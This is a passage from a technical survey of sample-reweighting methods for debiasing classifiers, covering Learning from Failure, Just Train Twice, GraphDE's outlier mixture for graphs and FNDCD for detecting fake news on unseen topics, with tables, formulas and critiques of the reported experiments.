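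Learning from Failure (2020), by Nam and colleagues, removed the need to know the bias in advance. It assumes only that the spurious cue is easier to learn than the stable feature. It trains the biased reference model and the second model at the same time, and weights each example by the reference model's share of their combined loss. Just Train Twice (2021), by Liu and colleagues, does not need a special loss for the biased model. It trains the first classifier briefly, then includes $\lambda$ copies of each example that classifier got wrong in the second model's training data.

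The next table applies these rules to the cow photographs. The reference assigns probability 0.95 to the label that the background suggests. For Learning from Failure, the second model assigns probability 0.8 to every correct label. In the table, $p$ is the reference's probability for the correct label, and $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the reference and the second model.

| | Weight | Typical photograph | Exception |
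|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* | $1-p$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues | $\ell_B/(\ell_B+\ell_D)$ | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues | 1 if correct, $\lambda$ if wrong | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Inverse probability, Do and colleagues | $\min(1/p,\gamma)$ | 1.05 | 20 |

The first and last rules give the same ratio here, 19 to 1, but with more classes $1/p$ weights the exceptions much more heavily. Under Learning from Failure the ratio is about 5 to 1, and it changes as the second model improves. Only the last rule is meant to estimate a probability from causal inference, while the others are heuristics that rank examples in a similar order.

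### Results on digits, objects and faces

Do and colleagues compared these weights with other methods on images with a known bias, including the coloured digits of Colored MNIST. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of object usually has its own type of distortion, such as blur or noise. In the test images, the colour or distortion is unrelated to the class, so about 90% are bias-conflicting. All methods used the same networks and image augmentation. One of the other methods, Ahn and colleagues' PGD, samples each example with probability proportional to the size of its gradient in a biased reference model.

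| Dataset and share of bias-conflicting images | ERM | Learning from Failure | PGD | Do and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 34.6% | 53.4% | 47.4% | 51.6% |
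| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.6% | 70.5% |

PGD was slightly better at every level of bias on the digits, and Learning from Failure did best on the distorted objects with 1% exceptions. Do and colleagues' weights did best on two datasets of real photographs. The first, drawn from the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, tested recognition of blond hair after training on photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women. With 0.5% exceptions, the weights scored 87.5%, against 77.4% for ERM and about 78% for each of the other two methods. The second, BAR, has training photographs of actions such as climbing and diving in their usual places and test photographs of them in unusual ones. The margin over ERM was smaller there, 71.2% to 68.5%.

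These figures are comparable only within one paper. For Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, Nam and colleagues originally reported 63.4% for Learning from Failure and 35.3% for ERM. Do and colleagues traced part of the variation to the reference model, whose loss sometimes jumped into the hundreds and never recovered when the model lacked batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal values.

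An experiment in their appendix tests the theory more directly. If the method works because the reference approximates $p(y\mid b)$, weights computed from the true bias labels should do at least as well as the estimated weights. They did on Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, reaching 96.2% against 95.6%, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 they reached only 36.5% against 45.8%. Something other than closeness to the true weights must explain the gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10. It could be the annealing, or the extra weight that the reference gives to images that are hard for other reasons.

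With the same true labels, a competing method, BiasBal, scored 45.5%. Instead of weighting the loss, it multiplies the classifier's probabilities by $p(y\mid b)$ during training and leaves this factor out at test time, so the classifier doesn't have to learn what the bias already explains. So knowing $p(y\mid b)$ is useful, but inverting it into a weight may not be the best way to use it.

### When the reference also learns the object

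The weights are informative only as long as the reference classifier doesn't use the animal's features. If it has also learned shape and gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a cow on sand, the weight drops from 20 to 1.1, and the method is close to ERM again. On Colored MNIST with 5% exceptions, Do and colleagues' reference reached about 90% test accuracy after ten epochs, so it had clearly learned the digits. No single stopping rule suits all datasets. One or two epochs worked best in this case, ten with fewer exceptions, and as many as 160 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

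A reference can also fit the exceptions without learning shape, by memorizing them one by one. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens within very few epochs and that generalized cross-entropy does not reliably prevent it. They instead train an image generator on the biased data, so its pictures of cows mostly show cows on grass. They then train the reference on the generated pictures, which keeps it from memorizing the real exceptions. Ciranni and colleagues treat the real images that this reference gets badly wrong as bias-conflicting, and they report better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks.

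Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*. Any reference model that learns from class labels will learn something about the class, so when it misclassifies a photograph, the cause may be an unusual background or an animal it cannot yet recognize. Their method, IRMCon-IPW, therefore learns the context first, without predicting the class. They define context as every attribute that does not determine the class, such as colour, texture or background.

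The method trains an encoder, a network that describes each picture by a list of numbers, to match a picture with an altered copy of itself among other pictures of the same class. This favors features such as the background, which helps distinguish one cow picture from another in a way that the shape of a cow does not. Training adds a penalty when rescaling the similarity scores for one class would reduce that class's loss. This penalty is the invariant risk minimization of Arjovsky and colleagues with classes as the environments, and it should remove features that help with matching in only some classes. A biased classifier then predicts the class from the encoder's numbers alone. The final weight is the loss ratio from Learning from Failure, not an inverse frequency as the "IPW" in the method's name suggests.

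On Colored MNIST with 0.1% exceptions, IRMCon-IPW scored 66.7%, compared with 56.8% for Learning from Failure and 20.4% for ERM. With 0.5% exceptions, the scores were 81.0%, 77.0% and 42.9%. On BAR with 1% exceptions, IRMCon-IPW scored 55.3%, while Learning from Failure scored 48.1%, below ERM's 52.9%. Qi and colleagues chose their models using a fifth of the unbiased test images, which a user with only biased data wouldn't have.

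In practice, the method does not fully separate context from class. When very few samples depart from the usual pairing of context and class, a training batch may contain only one context per class, so the method uses the biased classifier from Learning from Failure to assemble more varied batches. Separation also fails when a context appears with only one class. In BAR, pools appear almost only with diving, so the encoder cannot treat the pool as varying independently of the action. Inverse probability weighting has the same problem, called lack of overlap, even when the contexts are recorded.

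### When the spurious cue is not the easier one

All these methods assume that the reference classifier learns the spurious cue before the stable feature. *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of bias-conflicting digits over a wide range. Its method weights each example by $(1-p)^q$, a generalization of the $1-p$ rule, and also trains the networks to reconstruct the images.

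| Share of bias-conflicting digits | ERM | Learning from Failure | Vandenhirtz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| 2% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 71.6% |

When 20% of the images are exceptions to the usual pairing of colour and digit, Learning from Failure scores almost 25 points lower than ordinary training. Vandenhirtz and colleagues conclude that the method's assumption, that colour is easier to learn than the digit, probably does not hold there. Colour is as visible as before, but it predicts the wrong digit for a fifth of the images, so the biased classifier can reduce its training error by learning the digits too. Its remaining errors are then more likely to be on badly written digits than on unusual colours, and those errors get more weight when the second model is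 trained.

The same can happen on real photographs. On Do and colleagues' face data with 5% exceptions, Learning from Failure scored 80.2% and ERM 86.4%. Qi and colleagues found that it also did much worse than ERM on digits whose colours were balanced from the start. Using these methods on data that may or may not be biased can therefore lower accuracy.

A user could detect the harm with a validation set that has group labels. Liu and colleagues tuned each method on the CelebA faces twice, once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy, which needs no group labels. Tuning for average accuracy lowered the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice from 81.1% to 40.6%, and that of Learning from Failure from 77.2% to 24.4%. A small labelled set was enough for Just Train Twice, which reached 82.2% worst-group accuracy with 993 group-labelled validation images, a twentieth of the original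 set.

### How many exceptions the reference finds

Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, measured how well a biased model can identify bias-conflicting images. Their training set had 55,000 coloured digits, of which 249 were bias-conflicting. Within each class, they took the fraction $t$ of images to whose correct label the biased model gave the lowest probability, and put them into a presumed minority group. Precision is the share of this group that is bias-conflicting, and recall is the share of all bias-conflicting images that the group contains.

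With $t=0.0005$, the group had about 28 images. Precision was 1, but recall was below 20%. Precision stayed close to 1 up to $t=0.003$, or 165 images, and fell below 40% at $t=0.01$, or 550 images. This drop is weak evidence against the ranking, because only 249 bias-conflicting images exist and precision in a group of 550 therefore cannot exceed 45%. The biased model ranked most of the bias-conflicting images near the top, but choosing $t$ was difficult.

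Asaad and colleagues compute one gradient on ordinary batches and another on batches with more of the presumed minority, then move the network further in the direction of the second gradient minus the first. Even with only 28 images, the method scored about 70% when tuned for test accuracy, compared with 35% for ERM.

On less artificial data, the selection is much less precise. For each of four datasets, Liu and colleagues measured how well the error set of Just Train Twice captured the group with the lowest accuracy. Recall was 67% to 97%, but precision was only 2% to 19%, although that group made up about 1% of the data. Precision was highest on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and most birds appear on a matching background. Much of the rest of the error set came from other groups that ERM handles badly, such as landbirds on water.

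Waterbirds on water were also over-represented in that error set, by a factor of 2.4, although their background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, so part of the method's gain seems to come from balancing the classes. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with another from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The mix of groups in the set apparently matters more than which images represent them.

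### Wrong labels

Suppose that only 5 of the 1,000 photographs break the grass rule, and that an annotator mislabels 1% of all photographs at random. Nearly all of the 10 mislabeled photographs are among the 995 typical ones, and the wrong labels conflict with the background. A reference classifier that uses only the ground will therefore misclassify 15 photographs, which look like exceptions to the rule, but two thirds of them are labeling errors.

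About 1.5% of the labels now disagree with the background, so inverse probability weighting gives each apparent exception a weight of about 67. The 10 mistakes rise from 1% of the data to a third of the total weight. A classifier that uses shape would still have a weighted error of 33%, compared with 50% for one that follows the grass rule. But a large network can memorize all 15 apparent exceptions and bring its error to zero without using shape anywhere else. If there were 50 real exceptions instead of 5, mistakes would make up only about 16% of the apparent ones. The method is therefore most sensitive to wrong labels when the bias is strongest.

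Experiments confirm that wrong labels can harm these methods, some more than others. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), 1% random labels on Colored MNIST made Learning from Failure collapse after a few iterations, while the other methods compared did not collapse. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) reports that both Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice performed worse than ordinary training when a small share of the labels was wrong. The scores of mislabelled typical images overlapped with those of correctly labelled exceptions.

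That paper proposes scoring each image by the entropy of the reference's prediction, which is high when the reference is uncertain and does not depend on the label. In its experiments, entropy separated typical images from exceptions whether or not their labels were correct. However, the score cannot work with a perfectly biased reference. A classifier that saw only the ground would be 95% confident about each of the cow photographs, so all of them would have the same entropy. The score needs a reference that has also learned something about the animal and is less confident when the animal and ground suggest different labels, whereas Do and colleagues need one that ignores the animal.

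## GraphDE: down-weighting inferred outliers in graph data

Raising the weight of badly fitted examples also raises the weight of wrong labels. If most of the bad fits are errors, or come from a source that doesn't matter for the task, it makes more sense to lower their weight. *GraphDE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this for graphs.

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly updates its description of each node using the descriptions of neighbouring nodes. It then combines the node descriptions into a description of the whole graph and predicts a label from it.

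GraphDE assumes that most training graphs come from one main distribution and that the rest are outliers. The outliers are not labeled, so GraphDE estimates the probability that each graph belongs to the main distribution and uses this probability as the graph's sample weight.

### A mixture with a fixed outlier component

Let $X$ be the features of the nodes, $A$ the adjacency matrix (a table of which nodes have an edge between them) and $y$ the label. A hidden variable $e$ is 1 for a graph from the main distribution and 0 for an outlier. Li and colleagues call $e$ an environment variable, but it does not identify a particular place or period. All sources other than the main one share the value 0. The model factorizes the joint probability as

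$$p(X,y,A,e)=p(e)\,p(X)\,p(A\mid X,e)\,p(y\mid X,A,e)$$

The edges depend on the node features because similar nodes are more likely to be connected. The features do not depend on $e$, so unusual features alone do not make a graph an outlier. A graph is an outlier if its features predict its edges poorly, or if its features and edges together predict its label poorly.

Each of the last two factors has one component for each value of $e$. The two components for $e=1$ have learned parameters $\theta$. The label component $p_\theta(y\mid X,A)$ is the graph neural network that the user wants to train. The edge component $p_\theta(A\mid X)$ is a simpler model that predicts whether two nodes are connected from their features alone. If it were trained only on existing edges, it could give every pair of nodes a probability of 1, so training adds one randomly chosen unconnected pair for each edge.

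For $e=0$, there is nothing to learn because every edge has fixed probability $1/2$ and each of the $K$ classes has fixed probability $1/K$. This component only sets the quality of fit that a graph has to exceed to appear to belong to the main distribution, and does not describe what outliers look like.

### From fit to weight

The prior $\alpha=p(e=1)$ is the share of main data that the user expects. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability $w=p(e=1\mid A,X,y)$ satisfies

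$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_\theta(A\mid X)}{p_0(A\mid X)}\cdot K\,p_\theta(y\mid X,A)$$

where $p_0$ is the outlier component. Take a graph from a three-class problem, with $\alpha=0.9$ and 40 node pairs, half of them connected. The next table gives its weight for different qualities of fit.

| Probability the edge model gives to the true state of each pair | Weight if the true label has probability 0.95 | Weight if it has probability 0.01 |
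|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.004 |

A well-fitted label can multiply the odds by at most $K$, here 3. The edge factor is a product over all the pairs, so a slight advantage on each pair multiplies to a factor of 45. A graph with well-predicted edges can therefore keep nearly all its weight even when the classifier gives its label a probability of only 1%. Under this formula, detecting a wrong label on a graph with ordinary structure requires a very confident classifier.

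The training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed edges and labels. Each graph $i$ contributes

$$w_i\big[\log p_\theta(y_i\mid X_i,A_i)+\log p_\theta(A_i\mid X_i)\big]+(1-w_i)\big[\log p_0(y_i)+\log p_0(A_i)\big]-D_{KL}(w_i\,\|\,\alpha)$$

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes weights that are far from the prior. The middle term contains no learned parameters, so for fixed weights the classifier minimizes the weighted loss $J_w$ with weights $w_i$. The middle term also stops the method from improving its objective by setting every weight to zero, because each graph treated as an outlier incurs a penalty of $\log K$ for the label and a further penalty for the edges.

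Training in GraphDE-a alternates between an expectation step, which computes the weights from the current networks, and a maximization step, which improves the networks by gradient descent with those weights. A faster variant, GraphDE-v, treats each graph's weight as another parameter and learns it by gradient descent, but its lower bound is looser.

### What the propositions assume

Li and colleagues support the method with two propositions, both of which omit the divergence term. In the first, they show that the objective is weighted by the posterior, and that if the weights are perfect (1 for every main graph and 0 for every outlier), the networks can learn the best fit to the main distribution.

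The second proposition states the reverse implication. If the networks already fit the edges and labels of the main graphs at least as well as those of the outliers, the method will learn weights for the main graphs at least as high as those for the outliers. If the networks fit the main graphs optimally and do no better than chance on the outliers, perfect weights minimize the objective.

Each proposition assumes roughly what the other concludes. Together they make it plausible that good weights and good networks reinforce each other, but they do not guarantee that training will produce either. For the start of training, Li and colleagues rely on the observation that deep networks first learn simple patterns shared by most of the data. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) gives the corresponding condition for wrong labels, which is that correct labels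 must be in the majority within each noisy class.

A network may also fit the main data better because it uses a spurious feature. For example, a classifier that uses only the ground in the 1,000 cow and camel photographs gives probability 0.95 to the label that usually goes with that ground. With $\alpha=0.9$, the label part of the mixture then gives each of the 950 typical photographs a weight of 0.94 and each of the 50 exceptions a weight of 0.47. After retraining with these weights, the classifier gives the exceptions' labels a probability of 0.026 instead of 0.05, so their weight drops to 0.32 and continues towards zero in further rounds.

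The prior explains this result. An outlier component that gives each class probability $1/2$ produces labels that contradict the ground half of the time. If 10% of the photographs are outliers, this accounts for 5% that break the grass rule, which is exactly the share in the collection. With $\alpha=0.95$, the outlier component accounts for only half of the photographs that break the rule, and their weight settles at 0.5. A classifier that used shape would fit all 1,000 photographs and need no outliers, but down-weighting the cows on sand reduces what training gains from learning shape.

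### Errors, rare groups and high loss

Many methods for noisy labels train only on examples with a small loss. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) argues that the discarded large-loss examples can be critical for generalization, for instance when one class is rare. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) keeps such examples. It picks equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class and retrains the network's last layer on them. As the selection narrows to the highest-loss examples, a larger share of them comes from minority groups, such as cows on sand.

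*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) uses the uncertainty of the predictions instead of the loss to separate minority examples from mislabelled ones, much like the entropy score for images.

A compromise is to give hard examples more weight but discard the very hardest. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss. *DORO* (2021) found that test accuracy was lower and much less stable with DRO than with ordinary training, even though DRO's training loss fell steadily. The paper attributes the instability to outliers and modifies DRO to exclude the highest-loss examples, which improved both accuracy and stability. *Contextures* (2025) discusses the same problem on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants and acknowledges the objection that high-loss examples are not necessarily outliers.

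Wrong labels do not always produce a high loss either. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests methods on data where up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are wrong and those in other groups are unchanged. Suppose annotators label 15 of the 25 cows on sand as camels. These wrong labels match the ground, so a classifier that relies on the ground gives the 15 mistakes a low loss and the 10 correctly labelled cows a high one. A mixture like GraphDE's would keep the mistakes and down-weight the correct labels. Raising the weight of high-loss photographs would favor the correct labels, although the 15 mistakes would remain in the data.

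### Results on contaminated training sets

Li and colleagues mixed outliers into training sets and tested on graphs from the main distribution. In their synthetic dataset, SPMotif, each graph joins a large base to a small motif, and the motif alone determines the label. The main graphs and the outliers differ in how the base correlates with the label.

The experiments paired GraphDE with four graph neural networks, or backbones. Two of these, TopKPool and SAGPool, drop less important nodes between layers. The other methods compared, DropEdge and GRAND, make training more robust by randomly altering the graph or how information spreads through it. The table shows test accuracy with 10% outliers.

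| Backbone | Alone | DropEdge | GRAND | GraphDE-v | GraphDE-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.7% | 65.6% | 73.9% | 75.1% | 76.6% |
| GAT | 65.0% | 62.8% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| TopKPool | 78.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| SAGPool | 83.6% | 85.7% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 89.4% |

GraphDE-a did best with every backbone. Its lead over GRAND was 5.3 points with TopKPool and 2 to 3 points with the others. The smaller leads are uncertain because many of the standard deviations over five runs were 3 to 5 points, though the leads are consistent across backbones. Neither DropEdge nor GRAND tries to identify outliers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mixture improves on discarding the graphs with the highest loss.

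The other three datasets use real data. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of up to 75 image patches, and its outliers have random noise added to the node features. Collab contains networks of scientific collaborators, with at most 45 nodes in the main graphs. DrugOOD contains molecules, the 6,000 largest of which form the main distribution. With GAT as the backbone, GraphDE beat the alternatives on all three datasets at every share of outliers from 0 to 30%. On Collab with 20% outliers, it led by nearly 5 points.

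GraphDE also helped when no outliers had been added. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that even the original training sets do not come from a single distribution. It could also mean that some of the original labels were wrong, or that these networks benefit from down-weighting difficult graphs for some other reason.

On Collab, accuracy changed only slightly as the assumed share of outliers, $1-\alpha$, rose from 0.05 to 0.7, and fell sharply beyond that. It peaked when the assumed share matched the true one, at 0.1 and 0.2. The edge model may explain why the prior had so little effect over this range. Raising the assumed share from 0.1 to 0.7 divides the prior odds that a graph is an inlier by 21, less than the factor of 45 from the edges in the worked example.

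Removing the edge term from the objective lowered accuracy on Collab at every share of outliers, and by more than 6 points when the share was 25%. Collab's outliers differ from its main graphs in size, so a graph's structure probably helps identify them. If a dataset's outliers had ordinary structure but wrong labels, the edge term could keep them from being down-weighted.

### The edge model as a detector

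Because new graphs have no labels, GraphDE detects outliers among them from their edges alone. Li and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random outlier as more outlying than a random main graph, which is 50% for guessing. After training with 30% outliers, GraphDE reached 95.5% on MNIST-75sp, compared with 86.2% for the best competitor. On Collab and DrugOOD it reached 72.2% and 69.2%, less than a percentage point above the best competitor on each.

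GraphDE's advantage did not hold across a wider range of data. *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 detectors on 35 datasets. GraphDE had an average AUROC of 60.4% and an average rank of 10.6, while the best method, SIGNET, averaged 75.9%. The detectors in this benchmark learned only from unlabelled main graphs, so GraphDE ran without its classifier. In Li and colleagues' own test on Collab with 30% outliers, removing the classification term lowered AUROC by about 3 points. The weak benchmark result is therefore limited evidence about the full training method, but it suggests that edges alone are often not enough to identify outlier graphs.

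### Cleaning data and generalizing to new environments

All the accuracy figures for GraphDE's classifiers come from the main distribution because of how Li and colleagues define the task. They replace the loss on outliers with a constant, so only the loss on the main data is left to minimize. "Debiased learning" here means keeping outliers from reducing accuracy on new graphs from the main distribution.

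With 20% outliers in the training data, they tested the classifier after every epoch on the main distribution and on the outliers' distribution. Accuracy on the main distribution rose and levelled off. Accuracy on the outliers' distribution rose at first, while the classifier was still learning from the outliers, and then fell as their weights dropped. On SPMotif, most outliers ended up with a weight near zero.

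This is the intended result when the goal is to clean a dataset. If the outliers are corrupted records and all future graphs will come from the main distribution, accuracy on the outliers doesn't matter. But a classifier for new environments must stay accurate outside the main distribution, and the curves show accuracy falling there.

The fall on SPMotif is especially informative because the motif determines the label in both distributions, so a network that used only the motif should do about equally well on both. The growing gap suggests that the network relied more on the base as the outliers lost weight. Those outliers had correct labels but paired bases and motifs differently, which was evidence that the base does not determine the label.

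*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of graphs to test generalization. The dataset has 18,000 graphs with three bases and three motifs. In the training set, each motif appears with its usual base with probability $b$ and with each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. The test set pairs bases and motifs at random. At $b=0.9$, a classifier that uses only the base correctly classifies 90% of the training graphs and a third of the test graphs, so high test accuracy requires using the motif. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) still follows this design, training at $b=0.5$, 0.7 and 0.9 and testing at $b=1/3$.

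GraphDE's reported experiments on SPMotif include no such test. Even so, *Causality and Independence Enhancement for Biased Node Classification* (2023) lists it among attempts at out-of-distribution generalization in graph classification. Gong and colleagues reuse GraphDE's factorization and posterior to detect fake news about unseen events, with $e=0$ now marking environment-biased samples.

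## FNDCD: down-weighting environment-biased news to detect unseen fake news

GraphDE lowers the weight of badly fitted graphs to protect accuracy on the main distribution. Gong and colleagues adapt its mixture to a harder goal, classifying news about events absent from the training data. The stated aim of their method, FNDCD (Fake News Detection by Causal Debiasing), is to find environment-biased samples and lower their weight so that only causal effects remain.

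### Judging posts on an unseen topic

FNDCD classifies a post using its text and how it spread. It represents the source post, comments and reposts as nodes in a graph, with an edge between two posts if one responds to the other. A pretrained language model, RoBERTa, turns each text into a list of numbers, and a graph neural network labels the whole graph as true or fake.

Fake news detectors usually perform worse on new topics. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (2026) reports that almost all the methods it compared lost performance on unseen domains. Gong and colleagues distinguish three things that change between topics: the words people use, how posts spread, and how both relate to the label. The third change is the most damaging, because posts with similar features can then have opposite labels.

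The FNDCD experiments change the language, platform, topic and class ratio all at once between training and testing. One classifier learns from 1,154 English posts on general topics from Twitter and is tested on 399 Chinese posts about COVID-19 from Weibo, a similar platform. The other learns from 4,649 general Weibo posts and is tested on 400 Twitter posts about COVID-19. About half of the training posts are fake, compared with 63% of the test posts.

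In the paper's causal graph, the causal variable and the environment variable both affect the label through the same observed record of a post. A sample weight multiplies the loss for the whole record, so lowering the weight reduces what the model learns from that record about the influence of either variable.

### What FNDCD changes in the mixture

In FNDCD, $e=1$ marks an environment-independent post and $e=0$ an environment-biased one. With two classes and a prior $\alpha=p(e=1)$, GraphDE's formula for the weight $w$ becomes

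$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot R\cdot 2\,p_\theta(y\mid X,A)$$

if the $e=0$ component gives each class probability $1/2$. Here $R$ is the probability of the post's edges under the learned edge model, divided by their probability under the $e=0$ component.

Gong and colleagues set the $e=0$ components to a standard normal distribution instead of GraphDE's fixed $1/2$. They do not explain how this yields probabilities, even though a draw from a standard normal is negative half the time and exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. The draws may be raw scores that the program converts into probabilities. These probabilities would average $1/2$, so the component would resemble GraphDE's with random noise added. The calculations below use $1/2$.

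Like GraphDE, FNDCD assumes that the node features, here the text, are independent of the environment. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a post's text should depend on its topic, and they rely on a domain-adapted language model to remove that dependence. They report no test of whether it does, and they leave better modeling of the link between text and environment to future work. If the dependence remains, the classifier can recognize the news event from the words.

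The prior is 0.7 for Twitter and 0.6 for Weibo, so FNDCD assumes that 30% of the Twitter training posts and 40% of the Weibo training posts are environment-biased. In testing, it sets $e=1$ for every post, so the inferred weights can affect its accuracy only through training. GraphDE instead averages the predictions of its two components, but averaging in a component that gives every class the same probability lowers confidence without changing which class ranks first.

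### Accuracy against a constant answer

The next table compares FNDCD with three of the eight methods in the paper. RoBERTa classifies the text alone, and GACL is a graph network trained with adversarial examples. UCD-RD aligns the training posts with the test posts, so it is the only one of the eight that uses test features during training. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class.

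| | Accuracy, Weibo test | Accuracy, Twitter test | F1 true, Weibo test | F1 true, Twitter test | F1 fake, Weibo test | F1 fake, Twitter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fake" | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0 | 0 | 0.776 | 0.773 |
| RoBERTa | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.459 | 0.585 | 0.711 | 0.619 |
| GACL | 0.601 | 0.621 | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.616 | 0.666 |
| UCD-RD | 0.631 | 0.591 | 0.510 | 0.371 | 0.621 | 0.583 |
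| FNDCD | 0.754 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.819 | 0.775 |

The first row follows from the paper's class counts (253 fake posts out of 399 on Weibo and 252 out of 400 on Twitter) but does not appear in the paper. A program that labels every post "fake" is more accurate than all eight competing methods in both settings.

FNDCD's accuracy is 12.3 points higher than the best competitor's on the Weibo posts and 7.2 points higher on the Twitter posts. It beats the constant answer by 12.0 and 6.3 points, or about 48 and 25 more correct posts. With about 400 test posts, the standard error of an accuracy is a little over 2 points, so FNDCD has learned something that carries over to the new topic. On the Twitter posts, however, its F1 score for fake news is practically the same as the constant answer's, and its F1 score for true news is 0.07 below RoBERTa's.

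Some of the competitors' figures are also hard to reconcile. With two classes, the F1 scores $F_1$ and $F_2$ determine the accuracy $a$:

$$\frac{a}{1-a}=\frac12\left(\frac{F_1}{1-F_1}+\frac{F_2}{1-F_2}\right)$$

The figures for FNDCD and RoBERTa satisfy this equation. For UCD-RD on the Weibo posts, the two F1 scores imply an accuracy of about 0.57, not 0.631. Averaging over runs with very different results could explain the mismatch. If so, these methods were unstable in this test, and a single average is a poor summary of their results.

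### No experiment isolates the weights

Gong and colleagues do not report training the same network on the same features with every weight equal to 1, which they would need to do to show that the weighting caused the gain. They also don't compare FNDCD with GraphDE, although the two differ mainly in the $e=0$ component. The baseline closest in design is BiGCN, another graph network, which scored 0.569 and 0.616. But FNDCD and BiGCN differ in more than the weights, so the gap could come from the architecture or the edge model.

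The experiment with different values of the prior $\alpha$ comes closest to an ablation of the weighting, because all the weights approach 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Gong and colleagues plot accuracy for priors from 0.2 to 0.9, so the plot doesn't include the unweighted case. They conclude that too high a prior reduces the debiasing effect and too low a prior leads to underfitting.

They chose 0.7 and 0.6 by this grid search but do not say which data they measured accuracy on. The plot's axis is labeled only "Experiment Acc.", and the paper mentions no validation set. If they used the COVID-19 posts, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high, because they are the best of several attempts on the test data. The competing methods did not have this advantage, because they ran with the default settings from their own papers.

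Gong and colleagues state that FNDCD uses no knowledge of the test data during training. But when discussing the inferred weights, they write that "debiasing using the test samples" brings the training and test distributions closer together. They do not explain how the test samples were used.

### CSDA: opposite weights from the same authors

A year earlier, Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2024) had proposed CSDA in *Less is More*. CSDA discards parts of a post's graph instead of whole posts. A network gives each node and edge a score between 0 and 1. The scores split the graph into a causal subgraph and a biased subgraph, each with its own encoder and classifier. CSDA uses only the causal classifier on new posts.

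CSDA also weights its training examples, but in the opposite direction from FNDCD. It trains its biased classifier with generalized cross-entropy, which makes that classifier rely more on the easy cue. Its causal classifier then weights each post as in Learning from Failure, by the biased classifier's loss divided by the sum of both classifiers' losses, so posts that the biased classifier gets wrong count for more. On the cow photographs, this rule gave typical pictures a weight of 0.19 and exceptions 0.93. FNDCD's rule gives typical pictures 0.82 and exceptions 0.19, as calculated in the next part.

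In 2026, Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, in *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement*, published a revised CSDA that has no sample weights. In their place, it has a loss that pulls the causal descriptions of posts with the same label together, and a restriction on when the biased classifier's loss counts. The three methods can be compared on FNDCD's two tests:

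| | Weight of badly fitted posts | Weibo COVID-19 | Twitter COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDA, 2024 | Raised | 0.732 | 0.672 |
| FNDCD, 2025 | Lowered | 0.754 | 0.693 |
| CSDA, 2026 | No weights | 0.701 | 0.697 |

FNDCD scores about 2 points higher than the first CSDA in both settings, a difference of roughly one standard error. Compared with the version without weights, it is 5 points ahead in one setting and slightly behind in the other. The methods differ in many other ways, and the 2026 paper does not compare against FNDCD. Still, if the direction of the weights were decisive, one would expect a larger difference between a method that raises them and one that lowers them.

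The 2024 paper includes an ablation on COVID-19 posts from the same platform as the training data. Without subgraphs, accuracy was 0.468 on Twitter and 0.612 on Weibo, lower than if every post had been given the same label. The complete method reached 0.725 and 0.742. The largest gain came from adding the causal classifier's weighted loss, which raised accuracy to 0.656 and 0.698. Because this step adds the loss and its weights together, the separate contribution of the weights is unknown.

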